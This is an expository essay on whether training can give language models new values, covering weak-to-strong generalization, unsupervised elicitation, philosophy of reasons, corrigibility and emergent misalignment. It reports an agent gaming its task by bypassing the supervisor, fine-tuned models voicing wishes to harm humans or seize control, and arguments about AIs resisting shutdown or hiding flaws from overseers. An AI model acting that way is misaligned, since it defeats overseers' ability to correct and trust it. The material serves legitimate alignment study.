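Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, describe mathematically how a weak teacher could bring out a strong model's knowledge. In their account, a language model contains many concepts, and the examples in a prompt affect how much weight each one gets:

P(answer) = sum over concepts *k* of P(answer given *k*) × P(*k* given the examples)

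One of their concepts is talking like a pirate. They told a weak model, Falcon 7B, to answer questions as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in pirate style that John Wayne played him, but the actor was Paul Newman. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers like this, it picked up faults along with the style. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct," which it could normally supply, it produced pirate talk and no rhymes.

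Somerstep and colleagues therefore put some of the weak answers into GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer the questions again. Still speaking as a pirate, it now named Paul Newman, and these better answers could serve as training data. In the formula, the weak examples affect only the second factor, the weight on each concept. The first factor, which includes the facts about films, comes from the strong model.

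Their proof that a strong model can overcome its teacher's mistakes assumes that the target is a concept, or a mixture of concepts, that the strong model already has. They argue that the problem can't be solved without some such assumption, because the learner never sees a correct answer. This does support the objection, but only for learners whose labels all come from a faulty source. It doesn't show that a learner with correct labels must already have the concept.

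More recently, AI agents have raised the PGR much further. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares two human researchers with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The humans spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data, with a half-billion-weight supervisor and a 4-billion-weight student. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, tasks they had not worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

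One agent cheated by ignoring the supervisor. It noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry because the point was to learn from the supervisor, but the result raises the possibility that a strong model can sometimes do without one.

### Searching for labels that fit together

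Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove the supervisor on purpose. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), is the one that Alizadeh and colleagues later applied to moral judgments. The model receives examples without labels and searches for a set of labels that fit together, using this score:

score = α × (sum of ln P(each label, given its example and all the other labeled examples)) − number of contradictions

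The first part is high when the model can easily predict any one label from the others, which suggests that the labels reflect one concept. The constant α sets how much this part counts. A contradiction arises when, for example, two different answers to the same math problem are both labeled correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by giving everything the same label.

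Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking a program's tests.

To avoid contradictions, exactly one claim in each pair must be true. Suppose we label the second and fourth claims true and the others false, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three (the probabilities here are invented). The log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If we reverse all four labels, the model might give each one a probability of only 0.4, for a sum of about −3.67. The two sets are equally consistent, so the sensible labels score higher only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty.

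There are far too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step, it gives an example the label that the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt.

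| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Wen and colleagues chose the blog post task because models are much better at it than people. People were right only 60% of the time, and training on human labels did not bring out the model's full ability. No person in the experiment could have taught the model to be 80% accurate, so it must have acquired most of the skill in pretraining.

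Two further tests suggest that how well the labels suited the model mattered more than their accuracy. Labels with as many mistakes as ICM's, but with the mistakes placed at random, worked much worse. When all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search corrected them as it ran.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model without human labels, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to earn high scores from it. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

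It is less certain that these results depend on ICM itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found that much simpler methods worked almost as well. When the model had to judge which answer was more helpful and harmless, a prompt with one randomly labeled example brought it within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. A random label carries no information about helpfulness, so the example can only have helped by showing the model what kind of task it had. On math, fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as using correct labels.

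Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. With the published code, the accuracy of ICM's labels on the helpfulness task rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. On the blog posts it peaked at about 65%. They add that the score on common misconceptions may be too high, because the consistency rule revealed which answers had the same label. These problems weaken the case for the algorithm but, if anything, strengthen the case for elicitation, because an ability that even random labels can bring out must already have been there.

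### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method, ICM, was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better, as if we happened to love poems about the sun. They then asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to pick the better poem, without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

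The model failed because nothing it received indicated that mentioning the sun made a poem better. A model of this size has the concept of the sun and could easily find the word in a poem. But ICM looks for labels that fit together under some idea the model associates with the task, and for a model trained on a lot of criticism, that idea is more likely to be fresh images or a good ending. Even if the search had landed on the sun, it could not have determined whether we like or dislike such poems, because reversing every label would leave the set just as consistent, and just as easy to predict for a model with no preference about the sun.

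Correct labels would supply what was missing. A learner might consider 1,000 rules of the form "the better poem mentions *X*," with a different word in each, and find them all equally likely. No number of unlabeled poems would help it choose among them, but labeled pairs would. A wrong rule has roughly a one in two chance of picking the right poem in each pair, so after 10 labels, about one of the 999 wrong rules would still fit (999 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 1). After 20 labels, the chance that any wrong rule still fits would be about one in a thousand. Real models don't learn in quite this way, but the calculation shows how little evidence it takes to single out a familiar concept.

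The labels wouldn't teach the model to recognize poems about the sun, because it already had that concept. But a model that came to choose such poems would have a new preference, if only a slight one. So the control shows what a model can't find out on its own, and it isn't evidence against learning from labels.

Real standards of conduct can be like the preference for the sun. People in an office might consider it tactless to praise a colleague in front of others, because it embarrasses everyone else. If a developer ran ICM on remarks from this office, the method would probably follow the ordinary idea of tact and label the public compliments "tactful." Those labels would be consistent with one another. ICM did well when Alizadeh and colleagues tried it on everyday conduct, but there the conventional view was also the intended one.

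Wen and colleagues accept that people would still be needed. They suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which answers follow them, and then check that the model has understood the principles as intended.

### Finding the wrong concept

In the poem task, the prompt gave the model no clue about what people wanted. More worryingly, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that models often don't follow the prompt even when it names the intended concept.

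They tested methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task, including several kinds of linear probe and a prompting method that uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. They did not test ICM itself, but Shrivastava and colleagues had found that this prompting method was about as accurate as ICM and used much less compute.

One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for whether it was true and an unrelated label for its political leaning. Every method found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. The exception combined the verdicts of many probes.

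Canavan and colleagues found a similar result with comments from news sites. They asked which comments were sexually explicit, but most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. In both cases the model received a plain description of the concept but applied a more salient concept instead.

Some features also seem to be more salient than others. The researchers gave the model a right and a wrong solution to each of a set of math problems, then added a distraction to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. What someone in the text believes is apparently very salient to models, which is worrying if that person is a user who hopes to hear that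 their presentation went well.

A further test mixed math solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the political claims, which have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues measured this on a scale where 50% means equal confidence about both. Some methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but all of them scored below 60%. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial. Still, a developer who used such a method to decide whether kindness matters more than frankness might get a firm answer that reflects only which idea is more prominent in the model.

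Mistakes like these are hard to catch on the tasks these methods are meant for, where nobody has correct labels. Canavan and colleagues could see them because they had correct labels to check against. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

### Where labels still add something

All these methods work by finding concepts that are already salient to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by showing that ICM, debate and several related methods all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the model. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial probabilities are a good approximation of the process that produced the data. If those probabilities are wrong, making the answers more coherent won't correct them.

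Training on labels can improve a model more than unsupervised methods do. Shrivastava and colleagues compared methods on the math and helpfulness tasks with more than ten times as much training data as Wen and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell almost to chance. Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit with Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than one trained on ICM's labels. On two especially hard tests, it reached 66% while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

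The objector can say that these extra points also came from knowledge hidden in the model, which just took more labels to bring out. That may be true, since none of these studies measured how much information the labels supplied. But the studies couldn't have shown that teaching is impossible, because nearly all of them used tasks that the student probably knew already. Hopper's reward network had no such prior knowledge when it learned to recognize backflips.

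A developer's choice of method depends on whether the intended standard is the one the model will think of first. If it is, a few poor labels may be enough, or none at all. But an office that disapproves of public praise will have to tell the model so, either through labels or by explaining why such praise embarrasses people.

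## Whether reasons can give a learner a value it lacks

Explaining why public praise embarrasses people will change an assistant's behavior only if the assistant is already inclined to spare them embarrassment. Someone who didn't mind embarrassing others could understand the explanation, correctly predict which compliments people in the office would dislike, and still give them. This is a second version of the old objection, about motives instead of concepts. An argument for a value has to appeal to something the listener already cares about, so it seems that no argument can give anyone a wholly new value.

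### Williams on what counts as a reason

The best-known defense of this view is the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* (1979). On what Williams calls the *internal* interpretation, someone has a reason to do something only if the act would serve some motive they have, while on the *external* interpretation they can have the reason whatever their motives are. He counts loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things good or bad as motives, along with desires, and none of these has to be selfish.

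He also thinks reasoning can do a great deal. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, but he doesn't. Deliberation can correct such mistakes. It can also help someone fit two projects into one week, work out what would make an evening entertaining, or imagine an outcome so vividly that they stop wanting it. People can therefore reason their way to new motives, but on the internal view they have to start from motives they already have.

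Williams tests the external view on Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. The family might still say that there is a reason for him to join, and Williams argues against that claim.

1. A reason has to be something a person could act on, so it must be able to help explain what the person does.
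2. Family honor could explain Owen's joining only if he came to believe that it was a reason to join, and with that belief he would acquire a new motive.
3. The family can't be content with just any way of giving him the belief. A stirring speech might do it, but they want to say that he would believe it if he thought about the matter correctly.
4. Correct thinking would have to start from motives he already has. If those led him to the army, he would have had an internal reason all along, and if they don't, he has nothing to reason from.

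Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen joined. We can still call a person cruel or selfish for ignoring other people's feelings. But Williams thinks it is a bluff to add that the person is being irrational.

How much this limits argument depends on which desires deliberation can lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes Michael Smith's optimistic view that all agents would have the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their own desires. Richard Joyce replies that their final desires would depend on the ones they started with. If Smith is right, enough information and reflection could in principle bring any agent to any value worth having, though that is a lot to expect of a mind whose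 initial desires are very different from people's.

Williams doesn't deny that the stirring speech might work, but he sets it aside because it wouldn't show that Owen had been reasoning badly. At the end of the essay he asks whether it is rational for a society to bring people up with motives such as a sense of fairness, and answers yes, insofar as the question makes sense. So his argument is about what people can reach by reasoning, and he accepts that they can acquire motives in other ways.

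### McDowell on upbringing and conversion

John McDowell rejects the fourth step. In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), he argues that a person can come to see a matter correctly without reasoning their way there from earlier motives. A good upbringing can bring this about, and something like a conversion might do so for someone who missed out on one. McDowell thinks people who come to see correctly in this way may be seeing reasons they had all along.

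Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An officer regularly lends army money to a merchant named Trifonov, who trades with it and repays it with interest. When Trifonov learns that the officer is about to lose his command, he keeps the last loan of 4,500 roubles and denies ever receiving it. Suppose the officer had trusted him as a friend. Trifonov may know what friendship is and what friends expect of each other, but he thinks only about his own interests, which give him no reason to repay someone who is no longer useful to him. Faulkner says a change of outlook is a conversion only if it leads to judgments that the person could not see to be true or reach by reasoning beforehand. Trifonov recognizes friendship but hasn't adopted it as a value, and more information about friendship would not change that.

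Williams replied that even after a conversion, what people have reason to do depends on their particular motives. A woman who has resolved to be virtuous, but knows she drinks too much, has to allow for that weakness and should not simply do what a perfectly temperate person would do in her place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McDowell's view can be classed as a weak internalism, since it ties reasons to what the person would want if ideally virtuous.

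Both philosophers accept that a person can acquire a motive that no argument from their earlier motives would have produced. They disagree about whether the person had a reason to acquire it, but someone training an AI system doesn't need to settle this dispute about the word "reason."

### Callard on acting for a value one only partly grasps

A conversion mostly happens to people, but they can also try to come to care about something they don't yet value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration* and regards it as a rational process, according to Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019). Imagine a student who finds classical music dull but suspects she is missing something, so she takes a music appreciation class. Her reasons for listening can't be a music lover's, because she doesn't yet hear what a music lover hears. But she isn't listening just for a good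 grade either, or she would stop once the class was over.

Callard says that the student acts on *proleptic* reasons, meaning reasons that the student admits she only partly understands and expects to understand better later. Becoming a parent can work this way too. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks people come to parenthood gradually. They spend time with children and imagine having their own, often in fits and starts, and the decision to go ahead is only one step in a longer change.

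Callard gives the same answer to a dilemma from Galen Strawson that closely resembles Meno's. Strawson argued that nobody can create a new value for themselves, because if the value follows from their old ones, it isn't new, and if it doesn't, they came to have it by accident. Callard answers that the student has a partial grasp of the value and works to improve it, so neither case applies to her. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal, since learning to value something in a new way is not a matter of satisfying the values one already has.

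A follower of Williams can object that these reasons are internal, because the student already wants to find out what she is missing, and Williams's list of motives is broad enough to include a vague wish like that. Callard could reply that a lecture on why people love Beethoven might satisfy that wish, whereas the student wants to love the music herself, and she doesn't yet know what that would be like.

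Callard's account still doesn't explain the first step. Someone with no inkling that music might be worth the effort would never sign up for a music class, so the inkling has to come from something other than aspiration.

### Minds that are already in motion

Yudkowsky makes a related point about minds in general in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He starts from a Lewis Carroll dialogue in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept a simple proof. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but it won't conclude that the two sides are equal. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this too and still draws no conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise lacks the habit of drawing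 conclusions from them. Yudkowsky calls such a habit a *dynamic*, something that happens in a mind, rather than information the mind stores.

Yudkowsky applies this to action with an invented word, "fuzzle," to show "why you can't argue fuzzleness into a rock." A mind might believe that it is fuzzle to pull a toddler off the train tracks, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that makes it do what it labels fuzzle. Adding the belief that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. Even a proof that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle will be useless unless the mind is already disposed to replace its own code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

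A commenter on the essay doubted that there is a clear line between telling a mind something and physically setting it in motion, since both change a physical system. A programmable mind can pick up a new dynamic from a weak signal, but a rock would have to become a machine before it could do the same.

A developer can put an argument for tact in a language model's prompt or train the model on the same text. In the prompt, the argument leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect depends on how the model already tends to respond to such arguments. In training, each weight moves by the step size times the slope of the loss. That formula has no term for whether the argument is good or whether the model finds it convincing. The developer can also leave the argument out and train on tactful replies alone.

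So limits on persuasion are not limits on training. Williams's argument, if sound, shows that Owen can't reason from his present motives to a motive for joining the army, and Yudkowsky's shows that more premises won't make the Tortoise draw a conclusion. Neither argument rules out producing the missing motive by changing a brain or a set of weights. Training, for example, can get a network with random weights to predict text without persuading it.

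The objector may reply that a motive produced this way was not learned for a reason, much as Fodor denied that a blow to the head could teach anyone a concept. That may be true, and it creates a practical risk, because training on bad examples can instill a bad disposition just as easily. But the objector would still be conceding that the system can end up with a value it lacked.

A system's existing dispositions can still affect training, though not by making the system harder to convince. For example, reinforcement learning can't reward a tactful answer that the model never gives. A capable system that knew it was in training might also behave in whatever way protected its existing motives.

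### Knowing and caring

In 2023 a dispute broke out over how much it helps that language models understand human values. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, more optimistic about alignment. He divided the problem in two:

- writing down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
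- getting an AI to care about maximizing that function

Barnett granted that nobody at MIRI had expected an advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. But an AI could understand them and still be no help with the first problem, because it might lie or stay silent when people asked. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to most ethical questions, which Barnett took as a sign that models were on their way to solving the first problem. He thought MIRI had presented that problem as hard.

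He had some evidence for this reading. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that doesn't keep her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares said Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom was "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The broom floods the room because its instructions to fill a cauldron leave out everything else Mickey cares about.

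Soares replied that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, but "the hard bit is in making it care." He has also said that pointing a powerful system at any goal at all is much harder than choosing the goal. His colleague Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good with language before it could match people at science, and that this had changed some of their models.

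Barnett is mainly talking about recognizing values and Soares about adopting them, so both can be right about a good deal. They can still disagree about how much recognizing a value helps a learner adopt it. In Barnett's favor, training needs a source of judgments, and a model that recognizes tact can judge far more remarks than a team of people could. But a function that is good enough to answer questions may not be good enough to maximize, because optimization finds the cases where the function is wrong, as it did with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

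The two sides also have different standards in mind. Barnett asks only for judgment as good as an ordinary person's. Yudkowsky has written about what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which Barnett regards as an ideal rather than the minimum needed to avoid disaster.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015 many people worried that an AI would pursue a badly worded goal to its literal extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. This is evidence about how models are disposed to act as well as what they know. But most requests give a model little occasion to choose between what its user wants and something else, so they are a weak test of what it cares about.

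Yudkowsky has offered a general reason to expect learning the right values to be harder than learning facts. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which give a mind grounds to correct it, whereas a mind with the wrong preferences can get everything it wants without noticing anything wrong. During training, developers can use labels to penalize the wrong preferences. Afterward, people can correct the system only if they are still able to change it, and a capable system might prevent that.

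### Starting with a willingness to be corrected

A developer might therefore first try to instill one small disposition, a willingness to be corrected, and rely on it to bring in the other values. This would get around the problem Williams raised, because later arguments and corrections would have a motive to appeal to. When Yudkowsky's imaginary mind heard the proof, it lacked a similar disposition, a readiness to exchange its code for something better. Researchers call the willingness to accept correction and shutdown *corrigibility*.

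Bensinger criticized an earlier version of this idea, in which programmers tell a simple AI to discard its first values once it is clever enough to understand the right ones. He pointed out that the programmers would have to write that instruction in code, and that there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant. Their imperfect understanding of human values would keep shaping the AI's behavior long after the AI understood those values better than they had. This criticism is weaker for a pretrained model, which can interpret such an instruction quite well but still needs the disposition to follow it.

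In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argued that the first disposition doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose an AI wants, roughly, to help its overseers stay informed and in control. It may be mistaken about some of what they want, but it can still tell that they would want to know about its mistakes. So it helps them find and fix those mistakes, and if it helps build a successor, it tries to make the successor more corrigible than itself. Systems that start close enough to the target should then move toward it. Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction.

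A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *e* be the share of situations in which the AI evades correction. In each round of repairs, the developers fix a fraction *c* of these cases, and further training introduces new ones, *d*:

new *e* = (1 − *c*) × *e* + *d*

If *c* is always 0.5 and *d* is 0.04, *e* settles at 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08, wherever it starts. But an AI that evades correction probably hides some of its flaws, so *c* may fall as *e* rises. If *c* = 0.5 − *e*, then *e* stays the same only at 0.1 and 0.4. An AI that starts at 0.3 improves to 0.28, then to about 0.26, and slowly approaches 0.1. One that starts at 0.45 gets worse, reaching about 0.47 after one round. If *d* is above 0.0625, every AI gets worse, however well it starts. These numbers are invented, but anyone who relies on Christiano's argument needs to know where the edge of the basin is and whether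 a newly trained system falls inside it.

Yudkowsky doubts that the pull is toward correction at all. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down or having that goal changed, because either would make it less likely to achieve the goal. For this reason, he called corrigibility "anti-natural" in 2022. If he is right, a system that mostly wants to be corrected, but also wants something else, may come to resist correction as it gets better at planning.

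Another objection concerns an AI that accepts correction only because it is unsure what people want. It treats corrections as information, so once it believes it has learned everything people could tell it, it has no reason to accept more. It will then act on its own best estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. MIRI researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Christiano's AI is less vulnerable because it wants its overseers to remain in control, as well as wanting to learn from them.

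A learner must also learn to be willing to be corrected, and the examples meant to teach this may fit another disposition just as well. An AI might instead learn to want its overseers to be satisfied. It would then report the mistakes they were going to find anyway and hide the others. More correction would not fix this, because the overseers would never see the mistakes it hid.

Christiano offers some hope that training can instill the right disposition. Soares had compared training to natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced people who happily use contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison. He argues that if people had been bred for friendliness and corrigibility, they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the full range of present human behavior. He thinks careful breeding might eventually fail, but only at abilities far beyond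 those of people today. The comparison makes it plausible that selection can produce such a disposition, but overseers may not be able to tell whether an AI is corrigible, whereas breeders can usually tell whether a dog is friendly.

Even if the disposition takes hold, other values may not follow from it. An AI that is tactful only because its overseers want it to be has adopted deference rather than tact, and if they came to prefer flattery, it would flatter them. Aristotle required a virtuous person to choose virtuous acts for their own sake, and this AI doesn't choose tactful remarks that way. But it doesn't have to get from deference to tact by itself, because as long as it lets its developers keep training it, they can try to instill tact directly.

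## What training does to a model's dispositions

A developer who wants a pretrained model to be tactful can fine-tune it on tactful replies. If the model then replies tactfully without being asked to, training may have selected a tactful character from the many the model could already play, or it may have built a disposition that none of those characters had.

Either way, the model gains a disposition it lacked. But if training can only choose among existing characters, a developer can't get a disposition that none of them has, and the chosen character may come with unwanted traits.

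Networks without any characters can acquire dispositions. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. It is still an open question what happens when fine-tuning is applied to a language model, which has already been trained on text about millions of people.

### The persona selection model

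Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call the first account the *persona selection model*. To continue a story plausibly, a pretrained model has to keep track of what the characters want. In their example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and what happens next depends on his ambitions. Post-training refines one character, the assistant. Marks and colleagues predict how a training example will change the assistant by asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request.

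On a strict version of this account, each example is evidence about the character. Suppose a model gives "malicious programmer" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "ordinary programmer" the rest. The malicious programmer slips a security hole into half of his programs, and the ordinary one leaves a hole in 1% by accident. Each example with a hole multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so three examples raise the odds from 1 to 999 to about 125 to 1. But if the user had asked for a program with a hole, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied one, and the examples would not change the odds.

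These numbers are invented, and a careless programmer would fit the same examples about as well as a malicious one, so the account doesn't predict exactly how malicious a model will become. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is somewhat too strong. One reason is an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message instead of answering it. In the message, the user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers, about the odds of a dice roll, and a harmful one. The model wrote the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained model it came from gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had created a preference that affected even what the model wrote as the user. The chosen character's traits may influence everything the model writes, but in that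 case post-training does more than select a character.

### Four tests

Training should need little data to select a character the model already knows. It may also need little data to create a new disposition if the model already has the concepts involved, so measuring how much data is needed is better for ruling out selection than for proving it.

How far a trait spreads also helps show what training did. A character has many traits, so if training selected a character, untrained traits should appear along with the trained one. A trait that appears only in situations like the training examples is more likely to be a habit. An adopted value should also appear in new situations, but only where it applies.

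A third test is whether the trait survives later training on something else. This is better evidence of how firmly the model holds the trait than of where the trait came from.

Finally, researchers can look for a representation of the trait inside the model before fine-tuning. If they find one, fine-tuning did not create it. But a model has to represent cruelty to write a villain's lines, so finding that representation doesn't show that the model was disposed to be cruel.

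### A narrow fault with broad effects

The best evidence that training selects among dispositions a model already has comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

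Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, asked them 44 other questions, and counted replies that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, and the sets of correct answers caused none. A copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues also cite a team whose model, with 14 billion weights, gave misaligned replies 40% of the time while 99% of its replies remained coherent.

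A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned after the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not work just by undoing that training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also misaligned a reasoning model, although a reward conveys far less information than a sample answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the misconduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In their written reasoning, some of the models called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT."

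A further control supports the idea that the examples work as evidence about a character. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*, and the calculation about the two programmers predicts its effect.

To see what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then strengthened each one separately in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave. The most effective was a feature they call the "toxic persona," which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening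 it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehavior. Several of the other effective features were related to sarcasm.

The researchers built their list of features from pretraining text, so their method would have had trouble finding a feature that fine-tuning had created. Still, the result shows that a feature with a large effect on the misconduct existed before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide another kind of evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's internal state on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

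The misconduct was also easy to remove. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code cut the insecure-code model's misaligned replies to 0.1%, and about as many examples of good health advice cut them to 0.5%. The trait spread widely, had a counterpart inside the model before it appeared, and disappeared quickly. This is what one would expect if a little training had switched the model from one familiar character to another and a little more had switched it back.

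The account is worse at predicting how far a fault will spread. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe character spread further beyond its training subject when fine-tuning changed only a model's earlier layers than when it changed only the later ones. The training examples suggest the same character in both cases, so what a model learns from them also depends on which weights training can change.

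### Traits that form early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for traits inside OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, at 17 points during pretraining. They had the model continue stories about an evil character and about a harmless one. The difference between its average internal states in the two cases gave a direction for evil. Adding that direction to the model's internal state made its text more evil. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humor.

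Such directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. When the researchers added directions from early in pretraining to the finished assistant, it still showed the corresponding traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits such characters rather than installing them. However, the early directions were only a rough match for the final ones, with a similarity of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The traits also formed at different times, and humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

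The finished assistant evidently represents evil much as the pretrained model did. But the researchers added the direction for evil themselves, so this doesn't show that either model was disposed to evil. Adding the directions for evil and flattery had less effect after preference training than before, so post-training seems to have changed how readily those traits appear. Post-training may also create a few new representations. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and say that such features often concern behavior such as refusing a request.

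### When post-training changes a model's values

If post-training changes a model's values, repeated testing should show when. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. They measured a model's value on each topic by how often its answers were supportive, opposed or neutral.

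Values changed mostly during fine-tuning on sample answers, and they changed early. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a language model, hardly increased neutral answers but made supportive ones 15 points more likely. Each model moved toward the most common stance in its data, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Yet both datasets are normally used to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

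Preference training on two standard datasets then changed little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in values. So Bhatia and colleagues made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. They used one common method to train a model that already leaned toward supporting immigration. Training it to prefer the supportive answers raised its support by 53 points, while training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only partway toward opposition. A second method, which penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, had almost no effect in either direction.

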